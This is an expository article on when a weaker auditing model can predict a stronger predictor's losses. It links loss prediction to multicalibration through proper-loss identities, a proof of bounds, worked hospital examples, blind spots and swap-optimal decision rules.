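# When a weaker model can predict a stronger predictor's errors

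## What does it mean for a weaker model to audit a stronger predictor?

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes a case and returns the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease or a borrower will repay a loan. Auditing a predictor means looking for cases in which its probabilities are wrong. It is not obvious that a weaker model can do this for a stronger one, because the stronger model was built with more data and computing power, and its probabilities already imply an estimate of how often it will err. Work on algorithmic fairness in the late 2010s and on loss prediction in 2025 has given a fairly exact answer to whether it can.

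*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes an increasingly common arrangement in which a provider with large-scale data and computing power trains a base model, and many downstream users apply it to tasks and data that may differ greatly from the provider's own. Often the provider does not disclose what the training data were. A user might ask a large language model to sort texts into categories the user has just made up. A hospital might run a model that someone else trained on lab reports, while its own staff also have the patient's history. Such users want to know where the model fails on their own cases, so that they can collect more data there, check whether one group of people bears most of the mistakes, or decide when to ask an expert instead.

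American hospitals are already in this situation. ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Most hospitals evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of those models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a study in which nearly four in five hospitals used models from the company that supplied their health-record system, and 61% of the hospitals with such models had checked accuracy on their own data. Even hospitals that check may learn only a model's average accuracy, not which patients it gets wrong.

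### Losses and the true probability

Let $x$ be a case, $y$ its outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and $p(x)$ the predictor's probability that $y$ is 1. The standard for judging $p(x)$ is the true probability $p^*(x)$, the chance that $y$ is 1 given $x$. As Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, we can't observe $p^*(x)$ and can learn about it only through outcomes. A patient with a 70% chance of illness, for example, either falls ill or does not. If a thousand patients had exactly the same $x$ and about 700 of them fell ill, we could estimate $p^*(x)$ at about 0.7, but real cases seldom repeat exactly.

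The value also depends on which facts we take as given. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define the true probability relative to all the information available to the algorithm. A probability of 0.7 given an X-ray can therefore become 0.9 for some patients and 0.5 for others once we also include a doctor's examination. Here $x$ stands for the whole case, including facts that the predictor never received or did not use.

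A loss is a penalty that compares a prediction with the outcome. The main case is squared loss, $(y-p)^2$. A prediction of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Squared loss is *proper*, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predictor reports the true probability. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.22 for reporting 0.8, and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Absolute error, $|y-p|$, is not proper. With the same true probability, its expected value is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so training on absolute error encourages exaggerated predictions.

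Squared loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p-p^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(y-p^*)^2].$$

The first term measures how far the predictor is from the truth, and the second measures randomness that no predictor using $x$ could remove. Gopalan and Hu stress that the total loss does not determine how much comes from each term. For example, a predictor that gives every patient a 0.7 chance of illness has a loss of 0.21 if every patient really has that chance, and also if 70% of patients are certain to fall ill and the other 30% are certain not to. An auditor might help improve the predictor a great deal in the second case, but not in the first, where it is already perfect.

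The 0-1 loss counts plain mistakes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a paper on classifiers that may decline to answer, defines it as 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Applying it to a probability means rounding at one half. If the true probability is 0.9, predictions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 all round to "yes" and are wrong a tenth of the time. The true probability is still among the best reports, but many false reports do equally well, so 0-1 loss is a less sensitive measure for studying probabilities.

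### Calibration, and tests finer than calibration

A predictor is calibrated if the outcome is 1 for a fraction $v$ of the inputs to which it gives probability $v$. Of a hundred patients given a 0.3 probability of illness, thirty should turn out to be ill. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits of calibration for a user who treats the predictions as the true probabilities. The user's average loss is exactly what the predictions imply, and no other rule based only on the predictions would have given a lower average loss.

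Both guarantees are weak because they hold only on average over everyone given the same prediction. If half of all patients fall ill, a predictor that returns 0.5 for every patient is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Gopalan and Hu describe a less extreme case, in which a disease-risk model is calibrated across the population but wrong for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect overall calibration much.

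Multicalibration closes this gap with a stricter condition than calibration. Suppose that fifty of the hundred patients at 0.3 are over seventy, and that twenty of these older patients are ill, along with ten of the younger ones. The predictor is calibrated on the hundred, since thirty are ill, but it is 0.1 too low for the older patients and 0.1 too high for the younger ones. To detect this, an auditor can weight each patient's residual, $y-p$, by a number that depends on age, and average the results. Such a weighting is called a *test*, which is a function $c$ of whatever the auditor has access to, with values from −1 to 1. If $c$ is 1 for the older patients and 0 for the rest, the weighted residuals sum to 20 − 15 = 5, an average of 0.05 over the hundred patients. If $c$ is 1 for the older patients and −1 for the younger ones, the two errors add up instead of cancelling, and the average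 is 0.10.

A predictor is multicalibrated for a chosen class $C$ of tests if the average of $c \cdot (y-p)$ is close to zero for every $c$ in the class. Its multicalibration error is the largest such average in absolute value:

$$\max_{c \in C} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c \cdot (y-p)\,]\,\big|.$$

With only the two age tests in the class, the error is 0.10. The test that produced it is a *witness*, meaning a test on which multicalibration fails by a stated amount. Because the average is over all cases, a small group has little effect on it. A group with 2% of the patients and a prediction 0.1 too low contributes 0.002 to the average.

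The class of tests determines what an audit can detect, and a clean result covers only the tests in that class. If the tests may depend only on the prediction, the audit checks ordinary calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness, considered richer classes that cover every group some limited family of computations can pick out, such as combinations of four attributes or small decision trees. Requiring calibration on every conceivable group would require perfect predictions, which no learner can reach from a small sample. A predictor that did return the true probability everywhere would pass every test, because $y-p$ would then average zero in each kind of case separately. An established witness therefore proves that the predictor has missed something.

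### What "weaker" can mean

An auditor can be weaker than a predictor in computing power, information, or accuracy on the outcome itself, and being weaker in one way does not always mean being weaker in the others.

An auditor with less computing power may receive the same inputs as the predictor but can compute only simple functions of them. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, trained a deep network to classify the gender of faces, with 98.4% test accuracy on photographs like those it was trained on. On a different set of photographs, it misclassified 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men. Their auditor was ridge regression, little more than a fitted weighted sum, applied to a compressed encoding of each image. After seven rounds of auditing and correction, the error on women had fallen to 11.3% and the overall error from 5.4% to 4.1%, though the error on men had risen to 3.2%. The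 auditor received no race or gender labels as inputs, but it could still pick out the faces the network misclassified because the encoding preserved enough of what those faces had in common.

An auditor with less information has fewer facts about each case, perhaps only a postcode or the name of a ward. It may still have one fact that the predictor lacks or ignores. In an example from Gollakota and colleagues, a hospital has far less computing power than the developer of its X-ray model, but it also has the doctor's observations and the patient's history. If the auditor has no such fact, and the predictor has already extracted everything that the shared facts offer, there is no pattern left for the auditor to find.

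An auditor that is weaker in the sense of predicting the outcome less accurately can still have information the stronger predictor lacks. Doctors are the best-documented case. Algorithms commonly beat physicians on average, and *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) tests whether physicians can still add information. The method first sorts patients into groups within which no model in a chosen class can tell who is ill. Ideally, the patients in a group would have identical X-rays. It then checks whether the physician's judgment still tracks the outcome within each group. In one X-ray task, the physicians were less accurate than the algorithms overall, but their judgment improved on the algorithms for a subset of nearly 30% of patients, which the method identified in advance.

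This is possible because the predictor has already learned most of the difficult parts of the task, so the auditor only has to predict the residual, which is whatever the predictor left unexplained. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues took a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year and fitted decision trees at most five questions deep to its residuals, using 3,017 people whom the network had not trained on. Over fifty rounds of correction, the error fell from 19.3% to 14.7%. Neural networks trained from scratch on the same people, one for each combination of race and gender, had an error of 19.7%. The sample was too small to teach a network the whole task, but large enough for the trees to find where an existing network was wrong.

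The income result should be discounted somewhat, because fifty rounds of shallow trees make a fairly capable model, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that poor training of the original network may explain part of the gain. They also note that the auditor will miss mistakes that are too complicated for it, whether because it lacks information or computation.

### Two hospitals

An invented example shows the difference between the auditor's accuracy and its usefulness more clearly. Two hospitals, A and B, use a strong model to predict whether patients have a disease. There are four equally common kinds of case. The arithmetic is the same whether the model never received the hospital's name or received it and didn't use it.

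| Hospital | Prediction | True rate | Prediction minus true rate | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.22 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the prediction is 0.8 and the true rate is 0.9, so the squared loss is 0.04 nine times in ten and 0.64 once in ten, which averages 0.10. Over the four rows, the predictor's squared loss is 0.16. Predicting the true probabilities would give a loss of 0.15, so the predictor is close to the best possible. Its error rate is 20%.

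Now suppose a weaker model's only input is the patient's hospital. At A, half the patients have a true rate of 0.9 and half 0.3, so its best prediction is 0.6. At B, its best prediction is 0.4. At both hospitals the expected squared loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 for everyone, and the model's best yes-or-no guess is wrong 40% of the time. It would be a poor replacement for the strong predictor.

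The weaker model does better as an auditor. The strong predictor is calibrated overall. Among patients given a prediction of 0.8, the true rate is 0.9 at hospital A and 0.7 at hospital B, which averages to 0.8. Among patients given 0.2, the true rates are 0.3 and 0.1, which average to 0.2. Someone who had only the predictions and the outcomes would find no fault. But whichever prediction it gives, the predictor is 0.1 too low at A and 0.1 too high at B. If a test multiplies each error (outcome minus prediction) by 1 at A and −1 at B, the average result is 0.1, and the test requires no medical knowledge.

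With a hundred patients from A whose outcomes are known, the average residual has a standard error of about 0.04, so a true gap of 0.1 is two and a half standard errors from zero. That is decent evidence if the auditor checked only this split. An auditor who tried a thousand unrelated splits of the same size on a faultless predictor would expect about a dozen gaps at least that large by chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues raise the same worry about an auditor who, after the outcomes are known, produces a group that did better than predicted, since the learning algorithm may have handled that group poorly or its members may have been lucky. Their remedy is to hold the predictor accountable only for groups that an efficient procedure could have identified from the available data.

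Knowing the direction of an error is not enough to determine the loss. At hospital A the prediction is 0.1 too low in both rows, yet the loss is 0.10 in one and 0.22 in the other. At B the same two losses appear in the opposite order, so each hospital averages 0.16 and the hospital's name alone doesn't help predict which patients have the higher loss. The predictor's own probabilities imply a loss of 0.16 for every patient, which is correct on average but wrong in each of the four rows. If the weaker model receives both the prediction and the hospital's name, can it use the pattern it has found to better estimate the stronger model's loss?

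## When can the auditor beat the predictor's own estimate of its loss?

A weaker model that receives both the prediction and the hospital's name can beat the strong model's own estimate of its loss, because it can tell the four kinds of patient apart and learn each kind's expected loss from past outcomes. Gollakota and colleagues proved more generally that an auditor can beat the predictor's own estimate only if the predictor fails multicalibration on tests built from the auditor's features. Conversely, whenever the predictor fails those tests, some auditor of nearly the same kind can beat its estimate. The proof is short and uses one fact about proper losses.

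### Proper losses as tangent lines

Because the outcome is either 0 or 1, a prediction $v$ has only two possible losses. If we plot these losses above 0 and 1 and join them with a straight line, the line's height at $q$ is the expected loss of predicting $v$ when the true probability is $q$. With squared loss and a prediction of 0.8, the line falls from 0.64 at $q=0$ to 0.04 at $q=1$, so its slope is −0.6. Its height at $q=0.8$ is 0.16. Hospital A's patients with this prediction have a true rate of 0.9, so their expected loss is 0.10.

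Let $H(v)$ be the height of the line at $q=v$. This is the loss that the predictor would expect if its own probability were true. For a proper loss, $H$ determines the whole line, and *U-Calibration* (2023) gives a short proof. If the true probability is $q$, the best report is $q$ itself, so $H(q)$ is the lowest height at $q$ among the lines for all possible reports. The lowest edge of a set of straight lines is a concave curve, meaning one that never bends upwards. The line for $v$ touches this curve at $v$ and never passes below it, so it is a tangent to the curve, and its slope is the derivative $H'(v)$. Reading off the line's height at $y$ gives

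$$\text{loss}(y,v) = H(v) + (y-v)\,H'(v).$$

For squared loss, $H(v)=v(1-v)$ and $H'(v)=1-2v$. If $y=1$, the formula gives $v(1-v)+(1-v)(1-2v)=(1-v)^2$, which is the squared loss. Where $H$ has a corner, $H'(v)$ is the slope of whichever touching line the loss uses.

Conversely, any concave $H$ produces a proper loss by the same formula. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the general characterization for finite sets of outcomes to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

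In this picture, the excess loss from predicting $v$ when the true rate is $q$ is the height of the tangent at $v$ above the curve at $q$ (*Proper Calibeating*, 2026). For a prediction of 0.8 and a true rate of 0.9, the tangent is at 0.10 and the curve at 0.09, so the excess is 0.01, the square of the 0.1 error.

### The self-estimate and the advantage

$H(p(x))$ is the predictor's *self-estimate* of its loss on the case $x$. Gollakota and colleagues call it the self-entropy predictor, since $H$ is the Shannon entropy when the loss is the logarithmic one used to train most classifiers. They describe it as the predictor's expected loss on $x$ in a simulation that keeps the real cases but replaces each real outcome with the toss of a coin that lands on 1 with probability $p(x)$.

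A *loss predictor* is a model trained to estimate the actual loss from some features of the case, written $\varphi$. Training one is ordinary regression. The auditor runs the predictor on cases with known outcomes, records the loss on each, and fits a function $f(\varphi)$ to those losses. Its *advantage* is the squared error of the self-estimate minus its own squared error:

$$\text{adv}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{loss}-H(p))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{loss}-f(\varphi))^2\big].$$

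When the predictor is also scored with squared loss, its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, and the auditor's loss is the squared difference between its estimate of the predictor's loss and the actual loss.

After a prediction of 0.8, the loss is either 0.04 or 0.64, so an estimate of the expected loss, such as 0.16 or 0.10, can't match it in any single case. In the two-hospital example, the self-estimate has a squared error of 0.0576, and even an auditor who knew the expected loss in every row would have a squared error of 0.0540. Almost all of the self-estimate's error comes from randomness in the outcomes, which adds the same amount to both errors and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

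The choice of baseline affects what an advantage means. Suppose a faultless predictor returns 0.5 for half its cases and 0.99 for the rest. Its expected squared loss is 0.25 on the former and about 0.01 on the latter, an average of 0.13. An auditor could beat a constant guess of 0.13 just by noticing that predictions of 0.5 are riskier, which is clear from the predictions alone. The predictor's self-estimate already accounts for this difference, so an auditor measured against it gains nothing by noticing the same thing. The exact expected loss would be too strict a baseline because no auditor could beat it. Computing it also requires the true probability.

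Anyone who has the prediction can also compute the self-estimate for any proper loss, without any training or outcome data. If the predictor is calibrated, an auditor can beat the self-estimate only by using something besides the prediction, because the average loss among cases with prediction $v$ is exactly $H(v)$.

### The theorem

Let the loss be proper, with values between 0 and 1. Let $F$ be a class of loss predictors, also with values between 0 and 1, such as all small decision trees that take the auditor's features as input. Gollakota and colleagues build two other classes from $F$. The class of tests is

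$$C = \big\{\,(f(\varphi)-H(p))\,H'(p) \;:\; f\in F\,\big\}.$$

Each test multiplies the disagreement between a loss predictor and the self-estimate by the slope of $H$ at the prediction. The other class, $F'$, contains mixtures of loss predictors with the self-estimate:

$$F' = \big\{\,\text{clip}\big((1-\beta)H(p)+\beta f(\varphi)\big) \;:\; f\in F,\; -1\le\beta\le 1\,\big\},$$

where "clip" moves any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. With $\beta=1$ the mixture is $f$ itself, so $F'$ includes everything in $F$. A small positive $\beta$ shifts the self-estimate a little towards $f$, and a negative one shifts it away. Writing $\text{MCE}(C,p)$ for the predictor's multicalibration error on the tests in $C$, Theorem 4.1 is

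$$\tfrac12\,\max_{f\in F}\text{adv}(f)\;\le\;\text{MCE}(C,p)\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_{f\in F'}\text{adv}(f)}.$$

(In the published conference version, Gollakota and colleagues number it Theorem 7.)

The left inequality implies that if the predictor's multicalibration error on $C$ is at most 0.01, no loss predictor in $F$ has an advantage above 0.02. The right inequality implies that an auditor can exploit multicalibration error, since if the error is 0.01, some loss predictor in $F'$ has an advantage of at least 0.0001.

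The theorem depends only on whether the predictor passes the tests generated by the auditor's class $F$, regardless of the predictor's size, accuracy, or amount of training data. A weak auditor has a small $F$, which generates a small class of tests. It can still beat a huge model that fails one of them. If a model passes them all, that auditor cannot beat it, even if the model is mediocre, though a stronger auditor might.

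### The proof

Subtract $H(p)$ from both sides of the formula for a proper loss:

$$\text{loss}(y,p)-H(p) = (y-p)\,H'(p).$$

The left side is the actual loss minus the self-estimate. The right side is the outcome minus the prediction, multiplied by the slope. For a patient with a prediction of 0.8 who falls ill, the right side is 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12, and the loss is 0.04 against a self-estimate of 0.16. For a patient with the same prediction who stays healthy, it is (−0.8) × (−0.6) = 0.48, and the loss is 0.64 against the same self-estimate. Any pattern in the predictor's errors therefore reappears in the errors of its self-estimate, except where the slope is zero.

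Suppose now that a loss predictor $f$ has an advantage of $a$. Let $r$ be the self-estimate's miss, $\text{loss}-H(p)$, and let $\delta=f(\varphi)-H(p)$ be the amount by which $f$ departs from the self-estimate. Then $f$ misses the loss by $r-\delta$, and

$$a=\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}[(r-\delta)^2]=2\,\mathbb{E}[r\delta]-\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}[r\delta].$$

Replacing $r$ with $(y-p)H'(p)$ gives

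$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)\big]\ge \frac a2.$$

The product $\delta H'(p)$ depends only on the auditor's features and lies between −1 and 1, because $f$, $H$ and the loss all lie between 0 and 1. It is therefore a test, and it belongs to $C$. The predictor fails it by at least $a/2$, so it is a witness of that size. Once the auditor has trained a loss predictor that beats the self-estimate, it can construct this witness without a search, by subtracting the self-estimate from the loss predictor's output and multiplying by $H'(p)$.

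For the other direction, start with a function $\delta$ of the auditor's features, with values between −1 and 1, for which the average of $\delta H'(p)(y-p)$ is $b>0$. (If the average is negative, reverse the sign of $\delta$.) Use it to correct the self-estimate, but take only a small step, and let $f=H(p)+b\,\delta$. The same expansion as before gives

$$\text{adv}(f)=2b\,\mathbb{E}[r\delta]-b^2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]\ge 2b^2-b^2=b^2.$$

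If the correction moves an estimate below 0 or above 1, clipping it to that range brings it closer to the actual loss, which is always between 0 and 1. A witness of size $b$ therefore yields an advantage of at least $b^2$. Applying the first argument to the best loss predictor in $F$ and the second to the worst test in $C$ gives the two inequalities. Gollakota and colleagues note that both steps are familiar from boosting, which builds an accurate model by repeatedly correcting the residuals of the current one.

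The class $F'$ is needed for this small step, because an auditor can have useful information about where the predictor errs and still produce bad loss estimates. In the two-hospital example, a crude loss predictor might answer 1 for the two rows with high expected loss and 0 for the two with low expected loss. It identifies the right patients, but its advantage is about −0.31, far worse than keeping the self-estimate, because the expected losses in these rows are far from 0 and 1. The test it generates is still a witness, of size 0.03. Moving the self-estimate 3% of the way towards the crude answers changes it from 0.16 to 0.185 for the high rows and 0.155 for the low ones, which raises the advantage to 0.0015.

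### What the gap between the bounds means

The two bounds give the same condition for when an advantage is possible, but they leave a wide range for its size. A multicalibration error of 0.01 guarantees that some loss predictor in $F'$ has an advantage of at least 0.0001, and it allows an advantage of up to 0.02 in $F$, which is two hundred times as much.

Much of this range arises because a witness's size depends on how heavily its test weights the cases. For the two hospitals, the ideal loss predictor's estimates of 0.10 and 0.22 differ from the self-estimate by 0.06 in each row. The slope has magnitude 0.6 and the predictor's error is 0.1, so the witness has size 0.06 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0036. If $\delta$ is instead set to 1 or −1 with the same signs, the witness grows to 0.06, although the auditor has learned nothing new. Moving the self-estimate by 0.06 in the direction of this larger $\delta$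 recovers the ideal estimates, with an advantage of 0.0036. This equals $0.06^2$, so the guarantee of $b^2$ can't be improved in general.

The auditor's advantage grows with the square of the predictor's error, so even at the best possible slope, a predictor that is off by 0.01 in a consistent direction gives the auditor an advantage of only 0.0001. An advantage that small is easy to mistake for zero, so finding none is weaker evidence than it may seem that the predictor has no consistent error.

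In the two-hospital example, an auditor who already has the ideal loss predictor needs about 240 fresh patients for its advantage of 0.0036 to reach two standard errors. Testing the predictor's errors directly, with a weight of 1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B, takes about 60. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that loss prediction is "no easier (and not much harder) than auditing the predictor itself", which is right within the quadratic gap. But when an auditor can guess the relevant groups in advance, checking their residuals takes less data. Loss prediction is more useful when nobody knows which groups to check, since standard regression software can search a large class of functions for them. In Gollakota and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, advantage tended to rise with multicalibration error.

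### The largest possible advantage

The theorem bounds the advantage without giving its exact value. A few lines of algebra, which follow from the proof but are not part of the quoted theorem, give that value for an auditor who can use any function of its features. Let the features include the prediction, and let $q=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\varphi]$ be the fraction of cases with those features in which the outcome is 1. Given the features, the self-estimate's average miss is

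$$m=\mathbb{E}[r\mid\varphi]=H'(p)\,(q-p).$$

Since $\delta$ depends only on the features, $r$ can be replaced by $m$ in the expression for the advantage:

$$\text{adv}=2\,\mathbb{E}[m\delta]-\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\mathbb{E}[m^2]-\mathbb{E}[(m-\delta)^2].$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when $\delta=m$. The best loss predictor is therefore $H(p)+(q-p)H'(p)$, and its advantage is

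$$\mathbb{E}\big[H'(p)^2\,(q-p)^2\big].$$

The auditor can have an advantage only if its features shift the probability of the outcome away from what the predictor reported, on cases where the slope is not zero. If the features don't change the probability, $q=p$ and the best advantage is zero, no matter how complex the auditor is. Knowing that some cases are inherently more random than others doesn't help if the predictor's probabilities already reflect this.

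The auditor doesn't have to get $m$ exactly right. If it finds the correct pattern but only half the correct size, so that $\delta=m/2$, it still gets three quarters of the maximum advantage. With the correct pattern, it loses the whole advantage only when it overshoots by a factor of two, which for the two hospitals would mean estimates of 0.04 and 0.28 instead of 0.10 and 0.22. Real auditors also fit noise in the training cases, which adds errors unrelated to $m$, and the mean square of those errors is subtracted from the advantage. If the available advantage is 0.0036, typical errors of about 0.06 in the loss estimates eliminate it.

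Replacing $p$ with $q$ would reduce the predictor's squared loss by $\mathbb{E}[(q-p)^2]$. The slope in the formula is at most 1 in absolute value, so the auditor's best advantage can't exceed this reduction. Any auditor that beats the predictor's own loss estimate therefore has information that could also improve the predictions, reducing their squared loss by at least the auditor's advantage.

### The two hospitals again

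The table applies the formula to the four rows of the example, with squared loss.

| Hospital | Prediction | Slope $H'(p)$ | True rate minus prediction | Self-estimate | Expected loss | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.0036 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.0036 |
| A | 0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.0036 |
| B | 0.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.0036 |

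An auditor with the prediction and the hospital's name can have an advantage of 0.0036, about 6% of the self-estimate's squared error. An auditor with only the prediction has no advantage, because the predictor is calibrated. An auditor with only the hospital's name also has no advantage, even though the predictor did not use the hospital, because the average loss is 0.16 at both hospitals. If the self-estimate varied from case to case, this auditor would usually do worse than the self-estimate, because it could not reproduce that variation.

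Some standard methods can miss this pattern. A regression with separate additive effects for the hospital and the prediction finds nothing, because neither affects the loss on its own. Many decision-tree algorithms add one split at a time and keep it only if it reduces the error. Here, neither the hospital nor the prediction reduces the error as a first split, so such an algorithm may stop before it combines them. If the auditor fits the predictor's residuals $y-p$ instead, one split on the hospital is enough. The auditor can then estimate the loss as $H(p)+(q-p)H'(p)$, where $q$ is its corrected probability. For hospital A and a prediction of 0.8, the estimate is 0.16 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.10.

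So the theorem's equivalence holds between a class of loss predictors and the tests that class generates. It doesn't imply that an algorithm for finding one kind of pattern will find the other equally fast. In this example, the auditor that looks at the loss directly is weaker.

The available advantage in the same four rows depends on the loss. With 0-1 loss, the predictor answers "yes" at 0.8 and "no" at 0.2, and estimates its own error rate as 20% in each row. The actual error rates are 10%, 30%, 30% and 10%, each 0.1 away from the estimate, so the available advantage is 0.01. Here $H(v)$ is the smaller of $v$ and $1-v$. Its slope is 1 below one half and −1 above, so the formula reduces to the average of $(q-p)^2$. The auditor has found the same miscalibration as with squared loss, but the advantage is larger because 0-1 loss weights that miscalibration by 1 instead of 0.36. Advantages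 for different losses can't be compared without adjusting for these weights.

Logarithmic loss gives about 0.019 for the same rows, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover it because it has no upper limit. A prediction of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 if the event happens and about 4.6 if it doesn't, and the latter grows without bound as the prediction approaches 1. Gollakota and colleagues say that the theory extends to such losses with some care and with limits on how extreme the predicted probabilities may be.

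### Blind spots

The slope in the formula can be zero. For squared loss this happens at a prediction of 0.5, where the loss is 0.25 whether or not the event occurs. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a predictor that returns 0.5 for every input. Its self-estimate of 0.25 is always right, so no auditor can improve on it. But if the event happens in 90% of cases, the predictions are 0.4 too low on average, and the predictor fails even the simplest test, which gives every case the same weight.

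They call such a prediction a *blind spot*. The loss estimate of 0.25 is exactly right in this example, but a perfectly predictable loss can still be much larger than it needs to be. A prediction of 0.9 would have an expected loss of 0.09. This is a problem when someone uses loss prediction as an audit, because accurately estimating the loss at a blind spot doesn't show whether a better prediction was available.

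The auditor's advantage is also small for predictions near the blind spot. At a prediction of 0.6 the squared slope is only 0.04, so an error of 0.1 gives the auditor an advantage of 0.0004, a ninth of the advantage at 0.8. An audit based on squared loss therefore gives most weight to the predictor's confident answers. That may be what a user wants, but the audit tells the user little about cases the predictor considers close to a coin toss.

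In a footnote, Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing with several losses that have different blind spots. Such losses are easy to make because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, adding any function of the outcome to a proper loss doesn't change which prediction is best, since the forecaster can't influence the added amount. If we add 0.6 to squared loss whenever the event happens, a prediction of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.6 = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the blind spot moves from 0.5 to 0.8. The added amount does matter to the auditor, because it depends on an outcome that the auditor has to predict.

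Another option is a *V-shaped* loss, whose $H$ is an upside-down V with its tip at a chosen value. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) defines the family so that the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the tip, where it is 0. Such a loss describes someone who acts if the probability is above the tip and doesn't if it is below. Gopalan and colleagues explain that these losses form a basis for all bounded proper losses, so the others can be built by combining them. Apart from a constant, 0-1 loss is the member whose tip is at one half.

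The next table gives the available advantage if every case with a given prediction has a true rate 0.1 above or below it, and the auditor's features reveal which.

| Prediction | Squared loss | Squared loss plus 0.6 if the event happens | V-shaped loss with its tip at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.0081 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |

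The middle loss can be as high as 1.6, so fitting it into the theorem's range requires dividing it by 1.6. This divides its advantages by 2.56 but doesn't change the pattern. Together, the two versions of squared loss cover every prediction in the table, and the V-shaped loss covers all of them by itself. The V-shaped loss distinguishes predictions only by which side of the tip they are on, so it would be a poor loss for training a predictor, but this does no harm in an audit.

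A strictly proper loss has at most one blind spot, not always exactly one, as Gollakota and colleagues write. For example, if the added amount is 2 instead of 0.6, the slope of $H$ is $3-2v$, which is never zero for a probability $v$. But the loss is then mostly the added amount, so predicting it is nearly the same task as predicting the outcome. As the added amount grows without bound, the auditor's task becomes predicting the outcome better than $p$ does, and its advantage is the reduction in squared loss, $\mathbb{E}[(q-p)^2]$. The choice of loss depends on what the auditor wants to know, because a blind spot is harmless when the auditor cares only about the losses a particular user will bear, but can hide errors when it wants to find every error the predictor makes. One predictor can also be trained so that its self-estimates are hard to beat for a whole family of losses at once, which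 matters when many users share it.

### Losses that are not proper

Many models don't output probabilities. One might output only "treat" or "don't treat", with a loss assigned to each kind of mistake. Gollakota and colleagues extend the theory to any such hypothesis $h$ that is *swap-optimal*, meaning that no rule for replacing one output with another, such as changing every "treat" to "don't treat", would lower its average loss.

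Suppose the loss is 1 for leaving an ill patient untreated and 0.2 for treating a healthy one, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of illness exceeds one sixth. If 30% of the treated patients and 10% of the untreated patients are ill, the model is swap-optimal, because switching the decision for either group would raise its average loss, from 0.14 to 0.30 for the treated group and from 0.10 to 0.18 for the untreated group. If 20% of the untreated patients were ill, the model would not be swap-optimal, because treating that whole group would reduce its average loss from 0.20 to 0.16.

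Gollakota and colleagues prove that $h$ is swap-optimal exactly when each of its outputs is a best response to the outcome rate among the cases that receive it. The illness rates of 30% among treated patients and 10% among untreated ones can then serve as the probabilities that the model never reported. With respect to those probabilities the cost is a proper loss, so the self-estimate, the advantage and the theorem apply as before. The self-estimate is 0.14 for a treated patient and 0.10 for an untreated one, and the slopes are −0.2 and 1 respectively. If the auditor's features split either group into halves whose illness rates are 0.05 above and below the group's average, the available advantage is 0.0025 among the untreated and only 0.0001 among the treated. With these costs, an auditor will find missed illnesses much more easily than needless treatments.

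Swap optimality is a weak condition that a well-trained model should usually meet, and a simple adjustment of its outputs can enforce it. But a calibrated predictor that reports 0.7 fails it under absolute error, because a more extreme report would have a lower expected loss. To meet the condition under that loss, the predictor would have to round its probabilities to 0 or 1 before reporting them.

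Swap-optimality is needed to reduce the problem to proper losses, but the proof's central identity holds without it. With only two outcomes, any loss for a given output is linear in $y$, so the difference between the actual loss and the average loss for that output is still the outcome's residual multiplied by a slope. An auditor can therefore look for patterns in the losses of a model that isn't swap-optimal, using the average loss for each output as the baseline. But it is simpler to first improve such a model by exchanging one output for another, which requires no features beyond the output itself.

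## What can a weaker auditor know that the stronger predictor has not used?

The theorem takes the auditor's features $\varphi$ as given, so a weak auditor's chances against a strong predictor depend on what those features contain. Gollakota and colleagues sort auditors by the information they receive. Some receive only the prediction. Others also receive the predictor's inputs, such as a lab report or an X-ray. Still others have a *representation* of the case, a list of numbers that summarizes it, which may come from inside the predictor or from another source. Each kind of access has a matching form of calibration. If the predictor meets it on the tests the auditor can generate, that auditor has no advantage.

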